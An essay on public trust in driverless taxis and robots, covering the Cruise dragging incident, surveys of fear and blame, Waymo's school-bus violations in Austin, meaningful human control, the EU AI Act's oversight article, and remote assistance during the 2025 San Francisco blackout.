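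A strong reaction to a single crash can also be rational, because the crash may reveal a fault in every car with the same software. How much it reveals depends on how far the cars have already driven. Suppose a new robotaxi is either safe, with one fatal crash per 100 million miles, or dangerous, with five. An observer is 90% sure that it is safe, and then it has one fatal crash in its first 10 million miles. A dangerous taxi is over three times as likely as a safe one to have exactly one fatal crash in that distance, so the observer's confidence should fall to about 73%. But if the taxi has had only one fatal crash in 270 million miles, the observer should be almost certain that it is safe, because a dangerous one would have had about 13.

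This reasoning requires an honest count of crashes and miles, and the company supplies most of that information. The robotaxi company Cruise lost its permits largely because officials stopped believing what it told them. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her, and its software mistook the collision for a side impact. The car then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

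Cruise staff met state officials the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said the staff had not disclosed the dragging and the video they showed ended before it. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that employees had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection, but knew about the dragging and did not mention it. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company soon stopped its driverless cars everywhere. In 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. That December General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money they would need, so the crash was not the only reason the programme closed.

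Losing its regulator's trust was enough to stop Cruise's cars, but the AAA's figures suggest that the case had little effect on national opinion. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports that the share of drivers who were afraid rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in early 2023, months before the Cruise crash. The share was 66% in early 2024, a few months after the crash, and 61% a year later, according to F&I Magazine's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (2025) notes that the 2025 survey had 888 drivers and a margin of error of 4.4 points, so the small changes may be due to chance.

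### How much safer must the car be?

The participants in the best-known experiment on this question answered before driverless taxis were common. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked a national sample of Americans how much safer than the average driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. Others answered the same question about a human Uber or Lyft driver with a published safety record. The analysis covered 1,745 people. Only 11% of those asked about the self-driving car would accept one that was 10% safer than average, the level at which early release was the better choice in the RAND model. At 75% and 90% safer than average, more people would accept the human driver than an equally safe self-driving car.

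Participants also estimated what share of accidents would be prevented if everyone drove as they do, and the median answer was 66%. By that estimate, the typical respondent drives about as safely as Waymo's cars, which had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers. Those who rated their own driving most highly also demanded the most safety from self-driving cars.

Shariff and colleagues call these self-ratings inflated. They are probably right, but the answers to this question don't quite show it. If one driver in ten is reckless and causes 55% of crashes, the other nine can all correctly say that half of all crashes would disappear if everyone drove like them. A second survey avoided this problem by asking people to rank themselves against other drivers, since only half can be in the safer half. People again rated themselves too highly.

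In a 2018 study, Peng Liu and colleagues put a similar question to about 500 people in China and estimated that they would tolerate self-driving cars that were four to five times as safe as human drivers. That means 75% to 80% fewer crashes. Waymo's cars would miss that standard for police-reportable crashes overall but meet it for injuries, where the IIHS found 81% fewer.

A careful driver has good reason not to ride in a self-driving car that is only slightly safer than the average driver, but that hardly justifies stopping other people from riding in it, because the car may replace a tired taxi driver or someone who has been drinking.

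### Who gets the blame?

Researchers usually study blame with invented crashes. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described crashes that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control of the car, one driving and the other ready to intervene. When only one of them made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that one, whether human or machine. When the one driving made a mistake and the other failed to correct it, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

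Much of this difference came from the presence of a person. On a scale from 0 to 100, blame for the machine and its maker averaged 76 when the car was fully automated and 60 when a human was supposed to be watching it. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the gap between human and machine was about 17 points in the first two studies but under three in the largest, which had 2,000 participants.

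Others have found the reverse for partly automated cars. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* reports that study participants were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the driver. The evidence is more consistent when nobody is driving. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 people put little blame on the user of a fully autonomous car and a great deal on the manufacturer and government.

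A company that removes the human supervisor can therefore expect the public to hold it responsible for crashes. Blaming the company is fairer than blaming a passenger, but it gives companies a reason to keep a nominal driver in the car even if the driver prevents few crashes. Awad and colleagues worry that juries would be too lenient towards the makers of shared-control cars, and suggest that federal law set the safety standard instead.

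### Too much trust

People can also trust a robot they have just seen behave unreliably. In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology invited volunteers to follow a robot to a meeting room. For half of them, the robot first took a wrong turn into another room. While the volunteers were in the meeting room, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot, which carried a sign identifying it as an emergency guide, pointed towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had come in through.

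All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including those who had seen it get lost a few minutes earlier. The researchers then made the robot behave worse with small groups. When it pointed six people towards a dark room with furniture across the doorway, two went in, two stayed beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and only two left the way they had come.

The volunteers were on a university campus and may have assumed that nobody would put them in real danger. They also had to choose quickly, and the robot's sign gave them reason to think it knew more than they did. A hidden researcher was controlling it. Even so, the experiment undermines the idea that people are simply prejudiced against machines. They may refuse a robot they have only heard about and then obey one in front of them, much as the drivers in Volvo's test expected their car to brake.

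Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* that engineers should aim for "justified trust", which matches what the robot can do. A company could increase trust by giving its robot a friendlier voice, but to achieve justified trust it might sometimes have to make people warier.

### Distrust as evidence of danger

How well people's distrust indicates danger depends on what they have seen. Most Americans in the YouGov poll said that their town had no driverless taxis, or that they didn't know whether it did. Their belief that an average driver is safer conflicts with the evidence on Waymo's cars and should carry little weight against crash rates. But suspicion is a sensible response when companies do not publish their mileage.

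Local opinion can be better informed. A campaign group's poll of three Texas cities found that 36% of people in Austin considered autonomous vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Poll: Texans support autonomous vehicles, but want stronger safety standards*. Austin also had the largest share of people who thought Tesla should not operate its robotaxis, at 73%. The group wants stricter rules and may have worded its questions accordingly. Still, people in Austin seem to trust driverless cars in general more than people in Dallas and Houston do, but trust Tesla less.

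### Distrust as a preference

People may also dislike unsupervised robots for reasons other than danger. In another YouGov poll, 78% would pick a taxi with a human driver if the price and convenience were the same. hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* describes a March 2026 survey of 2,081 people in which trust remained limited even when the cars were assumed to be completely safe. KPBS (2026) reports that researchers at the University of California, San Diego, analysed older survey answers from 4,631 adults and found that about 85% expected driverless cars to lead to job losses.

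A preference for a human driver is a good reason to keep human taxis available, which places little burden on other people. Banning robotaxis because some people don't want anyone to ride in them would do much more harm, since it would take independence from blind passengers and might lead to more injuries. The objection still counts for something, because fear is unpleasant in itself and a frightened parent may stop a child from walking to school. But a city could reduce that fear by publishing good safety data, and could help drivers who lose their jobs without keeping less safe cars on the road.

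### Distrust as a refusal of consent

The most serious objection is that people on the street never agreed to take part. A passenger chooses to ride, but a pedestrian cannot avoid meeting the car. In the YouGov poll, 62% said they would feel unsafe as pedestrians in a city with driverless cars. The argument goes like this:

1. Nobody may expose other people to a serious risk without their consent.
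2. Driverless taxis expose pedestrians and other drivers to such a risk.
3. Many of these people do not consent.
4. So companies should not run driverless taxis on public streets.

As stated, the argument would also rule out human driving, since pedestrians never consented to that either. It also gives every resident a veto, which cannot work. If one pedestrian refuses the robot and another refuses the more dangerous human driver it would replace, the city has to overrule one of them. The people most at risk may not be the ones who object. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed driverless cars more favourably than regular drivers did.

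A weaker version of the argument is still defensible. If a company wants to try something new on people who can't avoid it, those people should have honest information and some say through a body that represents them. The company should also be able to show that neither the average risk nor the risk to those people has increased. Cruise failed to give honest information, so whatever agreement California had given was no longer worth much.

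Consent is a more useful test for robots in surgery than in war. A patient can refuse a robot without affecting anyone else's operation, but an enemy never agrees to any weapon, so consent is almost no help in deciding whether to use autonomous ones.

### The Austin schools

Austin's school district asked Waymo, on its students' behalf, to keep its robotaxis away from schools while students were arriving and leaving, until the company could be sure that the cars would obey the law. The district wrote to Waymo on 20 November 2025 that five of the cars' illegal passes of its buses had happened that month, after software updates meant to stop them. Its lawyer accused Waymo of continuing to endanger students "while it attempts to implement a fix", and described a car that passed a bus while a student was still in the road. Waymo refused the request and said that its cars safely handle thousands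 of encounters with school buses a week and do so better than human drivers, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026).

The district's distrust was good evidence, because the district had recordings of the cars' mistakes and correctly pointed out that the mistakes continued after the update. The federal inquiry into the repair a year later makes the district's doubts look even more reasonable.

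It is harder to say whether a pause would have prevented injuries. Suppose it had shifted 100,000 miles of driving near schools from Waymo's cars to human drivers. At the injury rates in the IIHS study, that would have caused about 0.12 extra injury crashes. If the pause had also prevented ten illegal passes, the two effects would have cancelled out if each pass had about a 1-in-80 chance of injuring someone. The real chance may be lower, as none of the known passes hurt anyone. But a lower chance could still justify the pause, because most injury crashes are minor, while a child crossing in front of a bus could easily be killed.

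The consent argument gives the district the stronger case, and Waymo should have agreed to the pause. The district was responsible for the children, who had not chosen the risk and gained little from the taxis. The pause would have applied only in certain places and at certain hours, and would have ended once Waymo showed that it had solved the problem. Waymo could reply that human drivers also pass stopped buses, and nobody asks all of them to stay away from schools. But police can fine those drivers individually, whereas only Waymo could correct or withdraw the cars that shared the fault.

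### Do people demand perfection from robots?

Jonathan Adkins is chief executive of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents the states' highway safety offices. In the association's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), he complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" human driving that kills more than 36,000 Americans a year. He wants officials to judge the cars by data from millions of miles, and not to overreact to a viral video or an isolated incident.

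He is right that we shouldn't require a perfect record. If a city banned Waymo's taxis because they sometimes crash, and people drove themselves instead, more people would probably get hurt. The experiments on acceptance also suggest that many people would reject a car modestly safer than the drivers around them.

Most critics ask for less than perfection, though. Among people who have never used a robotaxi, 64% told Cox they would want it to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. In a poll commissioned by a group that campaigns for stricter rules, 81% were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, but 61% said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns (Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). A standard somewhat above the average driver is also defensible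 for cars that share software, because a single fault can affect thousands of them at once.

Adkins's complaint does not apply to Austin's request either. The district had found a repeated fault, not an isolated incident, and it asked Waymo to follow a law that already applies to human drivers. A person who passed 19 stopped school buses would lose their licence, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because a fleet meets far more buses than any one driver. Still, a low overall crash rate doesn't excuse a known fault that endangers children. Adkins wants state and local officials to have enough information to identify new safety problems. Austin's school district had identified one, but it could not order Waymo to comply because Texas law leaves the regulation of driverless cars to the state.

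## Is there a better aim than full autonomy?

People who think unsupervised robots are the wrong goal should be able to say what engineers ought to build instead. They usually propose a machine that does much of the work but stays under human control. But "human control" can mean very different things, and on some accounts even a driverless taxi is under human control.

### Mindell's case for the middle of the scale

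David Mindell, an MIT historian and engineer who has developed and piloted undersea robots, objects to ranking machines by autonomy. His 2015 book *Our Robots, Ourselves* bases its argument on the history of automation in dangerous places. *Should cars be fully driverless?* (Dizikes, 2015) summarises several of his examples. Engineers long expected undersea vehicles to become fully automatic, but as communications improved, the vehicles proved more effective with even a little human contact. Planners first imagined the Apollo astronauts as passengers, but the astronauts ended up handling the moon landings with a computer's help. Airliners can land themselves in some conditions, but their pilots constantly make small corrections and catch mistakes, including those of air traffic controllers. Most military drones also have a pilot on the ground.

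Mindell also told IEEE Spectrum that Soviet spacecraft were more automated than NASA's, mainly because Soviet technology was less advanced. NASA's better computers made it possible to give the astronauts a larger part. He concludes that the most automated machine is often not the most advanced one. His argument can be put like this:

1. In space, under the sea and in the air, engineers expected progress to lead to full autonomy.
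2. In real use, the machines kept their links to people or gained new ones.
3. This happened because designers cannot foresee everything, and people on the spot notice what the designers missed.
4. Roads are full of things that designers cannot foresee.
5. So the best car will combine automation with a human driver.

He calls the goal a "perfect five", after the middle of Sheridan's ten-level scale. He means a machine whose user can turn the autonomy on when it helps. The term is unrelated to SAE's Level 5, which is the opposite of what he wants. He can't mean Sheridan's level 5 literally either, because at that level the computer acts only after a person approves, and a car that asked permission before every lane change would be unbearable.

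The historical pattern is real, but Mindell's examples don't show that it holds everywhere. Lifts and airport shuttles lost their operators permanently. Spacecraft and research submersibles are few and expensive, so a trained operator adds little to the cost, whereas a taxi company with human drivers has to pay one for every trip. The undersea vehicles gained human contact because communications improved, but better equipment can't remove the signal delay that limits contact with Mars rovers.

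### How his view of cars has held up

Mindell was wrong in 2015 to expect cars without supervisors only in niches such as college campuses, military bases and Disney World, where conditions are controlled and change little. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Mindell also said there was no evidence that removing human judgement would make driving safer. That was fair at the time, but the IIHS study has since provided some for Waymo's cars on city streets.

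His prediction that the fully driverless model would not be the most successful is harder to judge. Partial automation is well ahead by number of vehicles, since Waymo has only about 4,000 cars and Tesla's supervised system has far more customers. But that comparison understates Waymo's share of the driving, because a taxi works most of the day and a private car is usually parked. Waymo also reportedly wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

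Mindell was closer to the truth about what would go wrong. He warned that Google's cars, which later became Waymo's, would need perfectly updated maps and glitch-free software. Waymo's trouble with construction zones and school buses is roughly what he had in mind. He was also right that people would remain somewhere in the network, though they no longer drive. No single level on Sheridan's scale describes a Waymo well, because it is at level 5 while it waits at a broken traffic light for a remote assistant to confirm that it may cross, and back near the top a few seconds later.

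### Two scales instead of one

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks that the mistake lies in having one scale at all. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that Sheridan's levels and SAE's both assume that a machine can gain automation only if a person loses control. He uses two scales, one for human control and one for automation, which gives four combinations:

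| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Bicycle, piano | Digital camera, surgical robot that a surgeon steers |
| Low human control | Mousetrap, landmine | Airbag, pacemaker |

Shneiderman wants designers to combine high automation with high human control, especially in complex tasks that nobody fully understands. A modern camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure, yet the photographer has more control over the picture than with an older camera because there is less to adjust by hand. He accepts other combinations too. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, so he accepts low human control there, provided that engineers test the design thoroughly and keep monitoring it in use. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) applies his framework more strictly and treats high automation with low human control as a problem in itself. Its example is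 trading software that could destabilise a market before any trader had time to react.

He also warns about both too much automation and too much human control. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor, and the manual did not mention it, so pilots were not trained to override it. Too much human control can also be deadly, which is why some trains slow down automatically if the driver takes a curve too fast.

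Shneiderman is right that a whole machine can combine high control with high automation. A camera does this by dividing the decisions, so that the photographer chooses the subject while the camera sets the focus. But for a single decision at a single moment, more automation still means less human control. When a child runs into the road, the car either brakes by itself or waits for someone to tell it to. A taxi passenger has full control over the destination and none over the braking, and most passengers would want it that way. The two scales therefore give us good reason to ask which decisions people should keep, but they don't show that people should keep the split-second ones.

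*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for software. It argues that developers should build systems in which people work with AI agents before they pursue agents that work alone, because language models make things up, misread vague instructions and leave it unclear who is accountable. It also proposes measuring progress by how well AI works with people. The paper mentions robots and driving only briefly, and its argument is somewhat weaker there, because a car in traffic often can't stop safely to ask what its user wants, whereas a program can do so with almost no harm.

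Zou and colleagues claim as one advantage that having a person in the process makes it simpler to name the responsible party. It does, but this is also a worry, because that person may be a moral crumple zone, blamed for a result they had little influence on. Zou and colleagues also point out that researchers have no standard way to measure the workload these systems place on people.

### Tracking and tracing

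A person can be in the loop without having any real control. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* explains that this is why people in the debate over autonomous weapons began to demand "meaningful" human control, since nobody can supervise a system that acts far faster than they can think. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave the phrase a more exact sense. They set two conditions:

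- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances.
- **Tracing:** someone who designs or uses the system has a proper moral understanding of what it does, and its actions can be traced back to that person.

*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking depends on whether the machine's behaviour would change when people's reasons change. Engineers usually think of control as a causal link, like the one between a steering wheel and the front wheels. Suppose a driverless taxi is waiting at a junction when an ambulance comes up behind it. The patient's need is an excellent reason to move, so if the taxi stays where it is, it fails the tracking condition in that situation, even if it drives well the rest of the time.

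Tracing requires somebody at the taxi company to know how the cars behave around ambulances and to accept responsibility for that behavior. An executive who studied the test results before approving the service could meet this condition, but a remote assistant who sees a junction for a few seconds probably could not.

On this definition, a Level 2 car with someone at the wheel may be under less meaningful control than an empty taxi whose makers understand it. The drivers who hit an obstacle in Volvo's experiment could have taken over at any moment, so their causal link to the car was strong, but they had badly misunderstood what the car would do.

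Surgery makes tracing harder, because the reasons that matter differ from patient to patient. If a surgical robot finds an unexpected tumour, it has to respond to what this patient would want. A surgeon who has talked to the patient and knows the robot's limits can connect the patient's wishes to what the robot can do. SRT-H, the robot that clipped pig gallbladders, might help, because its planner puts each instruction into words that a surgeon could check before the arms move. If no surgeon is present, the engineers may understand the robot but know nothing about the patient, while the patient's doctor may know little about the robot. Tracing could still succeed if a doctor learned how the robot fails and then planned the operation in detail. It would be much harder if the robot had to change the plan during the operation.

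The tracking condition doesn't settle whose reasons should take priority when they differ, as those of a passenger in a hurry and a pedestrian at the kerb do. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* reports a deeper criticism. If moral reasons are facts that count for everyone, such as the fact that a victim is trapped, then a robot that responds to them is not responding to any one person. Tracking could then show that the robot behaves well, but not who is responsible for it. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* finds that medical writers often cite the two conditions but disagree on which conditions are essential.

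Even so, the definition is useful because the same test applies to supervised and unsupervised robots. It also means that a robot could be fully autonomous and still be under meaningful human control, so the two are not really alternatives.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes part of this idea a legal duty. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The article does not require a person to approve every action or watch continuously, so one doctor able to stop any of several robots might be enough in some settings.

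Article 14 does not apply to every robot. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. It also leaves cars to the EU's vehicle rules, although the European Commission must take Article 14 into account when it writes new vehicle rules. A surgical robot counts as high-risk if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, was to apply from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. On either timetable, Article 14 does not yet bind makers of surgical robots in December 2026.

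*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct from indirect control, which helps in comparing such rules. Direct control is a person's power to intervene, for example by overriding the machine. Indirect control is the confidence people gain from the machine's design and testing. Article 14 requires some direct control. The American directive on weapons relies more on indirect control, and American transport policy had dropped the assumption of a human driver by 2018.

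### Ways to divide the work

Engineers have several arrangements between a remote-controlled machine and an unsupervised one. The first three definitions below follow Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues (2024), in *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics*, who reviewed 42 papers on robots whose autonomy changes as they work:

| Arrangement | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared control | Person and machine act at the same time | A surgeon moves an instrument while software keeps it away from an artery |
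| Traded control | Person and machine take turns | A driver hands over on the motorway and takes the wheel back at the exit |
| Adjustable autonomy | The machine's independence rises or falls with circumstances | A rescue robot carries on alone when its radio link fails |
| Narrow operating domain | The machine works unsupervised, but only in a few conditions | A shuttle runs on an enclosed track |

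Shared control has a large advantage over taking turns because the person never stops acting, and so never suddenly has to work out what is going on. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, traces the idea to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s. Of the 195 recent papers it reviews, 49 concerned robots for disabled people, the most common use, and 35 concerned medicine. The evidence for the benefits of shared control is thin, since 41 of the papers had fewer than two participants and the median among the rest was ten.

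It also needs one person for every machine, so it can't relieve a shortage of surgeons or drivers. It suits tasks that someone wants to take part in anyway, such as steering a wheelchair.

Adjustable autonomy can serve people whose needs change. Reinmund and colleagues imagine a robot that helps old people with their medication. At first it only gives spoken reminders, and it does more if the person develops dementia. It is hard to decide who should change the setting, when and why. A rescue robot that becomes more autonomous when its link fails has the most freedom just when nobody can see what it is doing. If robots instead ask for help when they get confused, an emergency may leave hundreds asking at once.

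A narrow operating domain avoids the handover by keeping the robot out of situations it can't manage, and even Mindell accepts full autonomy within one. But the limits have to cover conditions as well as places. A taxi restricted to certain streets in San Francisco could still reach an intersection where the traffic lights have failed.

### How many robots can one person help?

Suppose that each robot in a fleet needs one minute of help every two hours. There are 120 minutes in two hours, so one person can serve at most 120 robots, and only if the calls arrive in perfect order. Real calls bunch together. If they come at random and each takes exactly a minute, the average wait in minutes is

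*b* ÷ 2(1 − *b*)

where *b* is the share of time the helper is busy. With 60 robots, the helper is busy about half the time and a robot waits 30 seconds on average. With 108 robots, *b* is roughly 0.9 and the wait is several minutes.

Pooling the helpers shortens these waits, since any free helper can take the next call, but it does much less when all the robots call at once. If one helper serves 120 robots and they all need a minute of help at the same moment, the last one gets its answer two hours later. Ten helpers serving 1,200 robots would take just as long.

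Waymo has about one assistant for every 43 cars. On the same assumptions, each assistant would be busy about 36% of the time, but if the whole fleet requested help at once, the last car would wait about 43 minutes.

### The San Francisco power cut

Something similar happened on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks when its fleet was small.

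According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities regulator, the first traffic lights failed around noon, and the cars managed for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for assistance began to far exceed their normal level, assistants took longer to answer, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended rides at about 5.55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area, and they stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, though not always because of the lights. In over 96% of these cases, the car eventually drove on by itself.

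Several accounts misreported the 1,593 stops as more than 1,500 stranded cars, nearly twice as many as were there. The consequences were still serious. One of the city's emergency dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and hindered firefighters heading to two fires.

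Average staffing needs would not have predicted this. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every crossing had needed a full minute of help, which is surely too high, eleven people could have handled the work if it were spread evenly over the eleven hours. If all the requests had come within one hour, it would have taken 117 people. Waymo has not published how many assistants were on duty that evening, but two months later it had about 70 for all its cities.

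Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He has a point, since Waymo could have suspended rides sooner. But the rule that made the cars wait was also part of their design. Shneiderman quotes a "law" named after the roboticist Robin Murphy that fits the evening: robots in real use fall short of the autonomy their makers planned, and the arrangements for human help then prove inadequate.

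More assistants would have helped only up to a point. Answering one question from each of the 829 cars within five minutes would take about 166 people. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the blackout also knocked out mobile networks, and a car without a connection can't reach an assistant. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, robotaxis were blocking one another in some places. Somebody had to move them in the right order, so answering each car separately might not have cleared the street.

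The better remedy for this kind of emergency is more autonomy, so that a car can get out of the way and park without requesting help. A car that can only wait in a junction until somebody responds has not really brought itself to a safe stop, and during that wait it arguably falls short of Level 4. Waymo has since built a system that notifies its cars when an area has lost power, so that they request help less often, and an alert that warns staff when requests surge.

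People on the ground still matter, because some cars will break down no matter how capable their software is. Waymo's own crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars that night. A California law now requires companies to connect emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds. From July 2028, a second law will require local technicians and allow fines when a robotaxi obstructs emergency services for more than half an hour, according to Infobae's *Multas para los robotaxis que entorpezcan emergencias por más de 30 minutos* (2026).

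### Does remote help only hide the driver?

Critics suspect that companies have moved the human labour out of sight instead of removing it. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked seven American companies about this, and his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven refused to say how often their remote workers help the cars. Half of Waymo's remote assistants are overseas, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) places Waymo's centres in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Tesla told Markey that its staff can steer a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

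Waymo's staffing does rule out the idea that people are secretly driving its cars. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide about 42 million seconds of attention a week, and Waymo says its cars drove over four million miles a week in February. That is less than 11 seconds a mile, even if nobody was ever idle. If the cars averaged 15 mph, each mile took four minutes, so they must have driven without help at least 95% of the time.

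But the remaining few per cent may include the most dangerous moments, and nobody outside the company can tell. Markey's report notes that every company promised its cars would ignore dangerous advice, yet a Waymo in Austin followed its assistant's wrong answer past a school bus. Markey is right to want the companies to publish how often they give help. They should also publish how long the cars wait for it and how often the answer is wrong. They can do all this and keep using remote assistance. The design would be sound if the assistants' work were visible, so secrecy about that work is a poor reason to reject it.

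The other suspicion is that designs that include people are only a step toward removing them. Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three driverless cars but have since relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress. In July 2026, American regulators cleared the way for robotaxis without steering wheels, and eventually without brake pedals, as ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports. Waymo responded to the power cut partly by making its cars request human help less often. Companies save money whenever a robot needs less help, so a robot designed to Mindell's "perfect five" may not stay at that level for long.

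Shneiderman expects machines to need less supervision once their designs have proved reliable and their surroundings have become predictable, as happened with lifts. The danger is that a company removes people to save money before it knows what they were preventing. A Waymo that no longer waits for human confirmation at a dark junction will block fewer ambulances, but no person will check its decision to cross. Waymo could count the collisions and near misses at dark junctions before and after the change, and it should publish the results before it has 20,000 cars.
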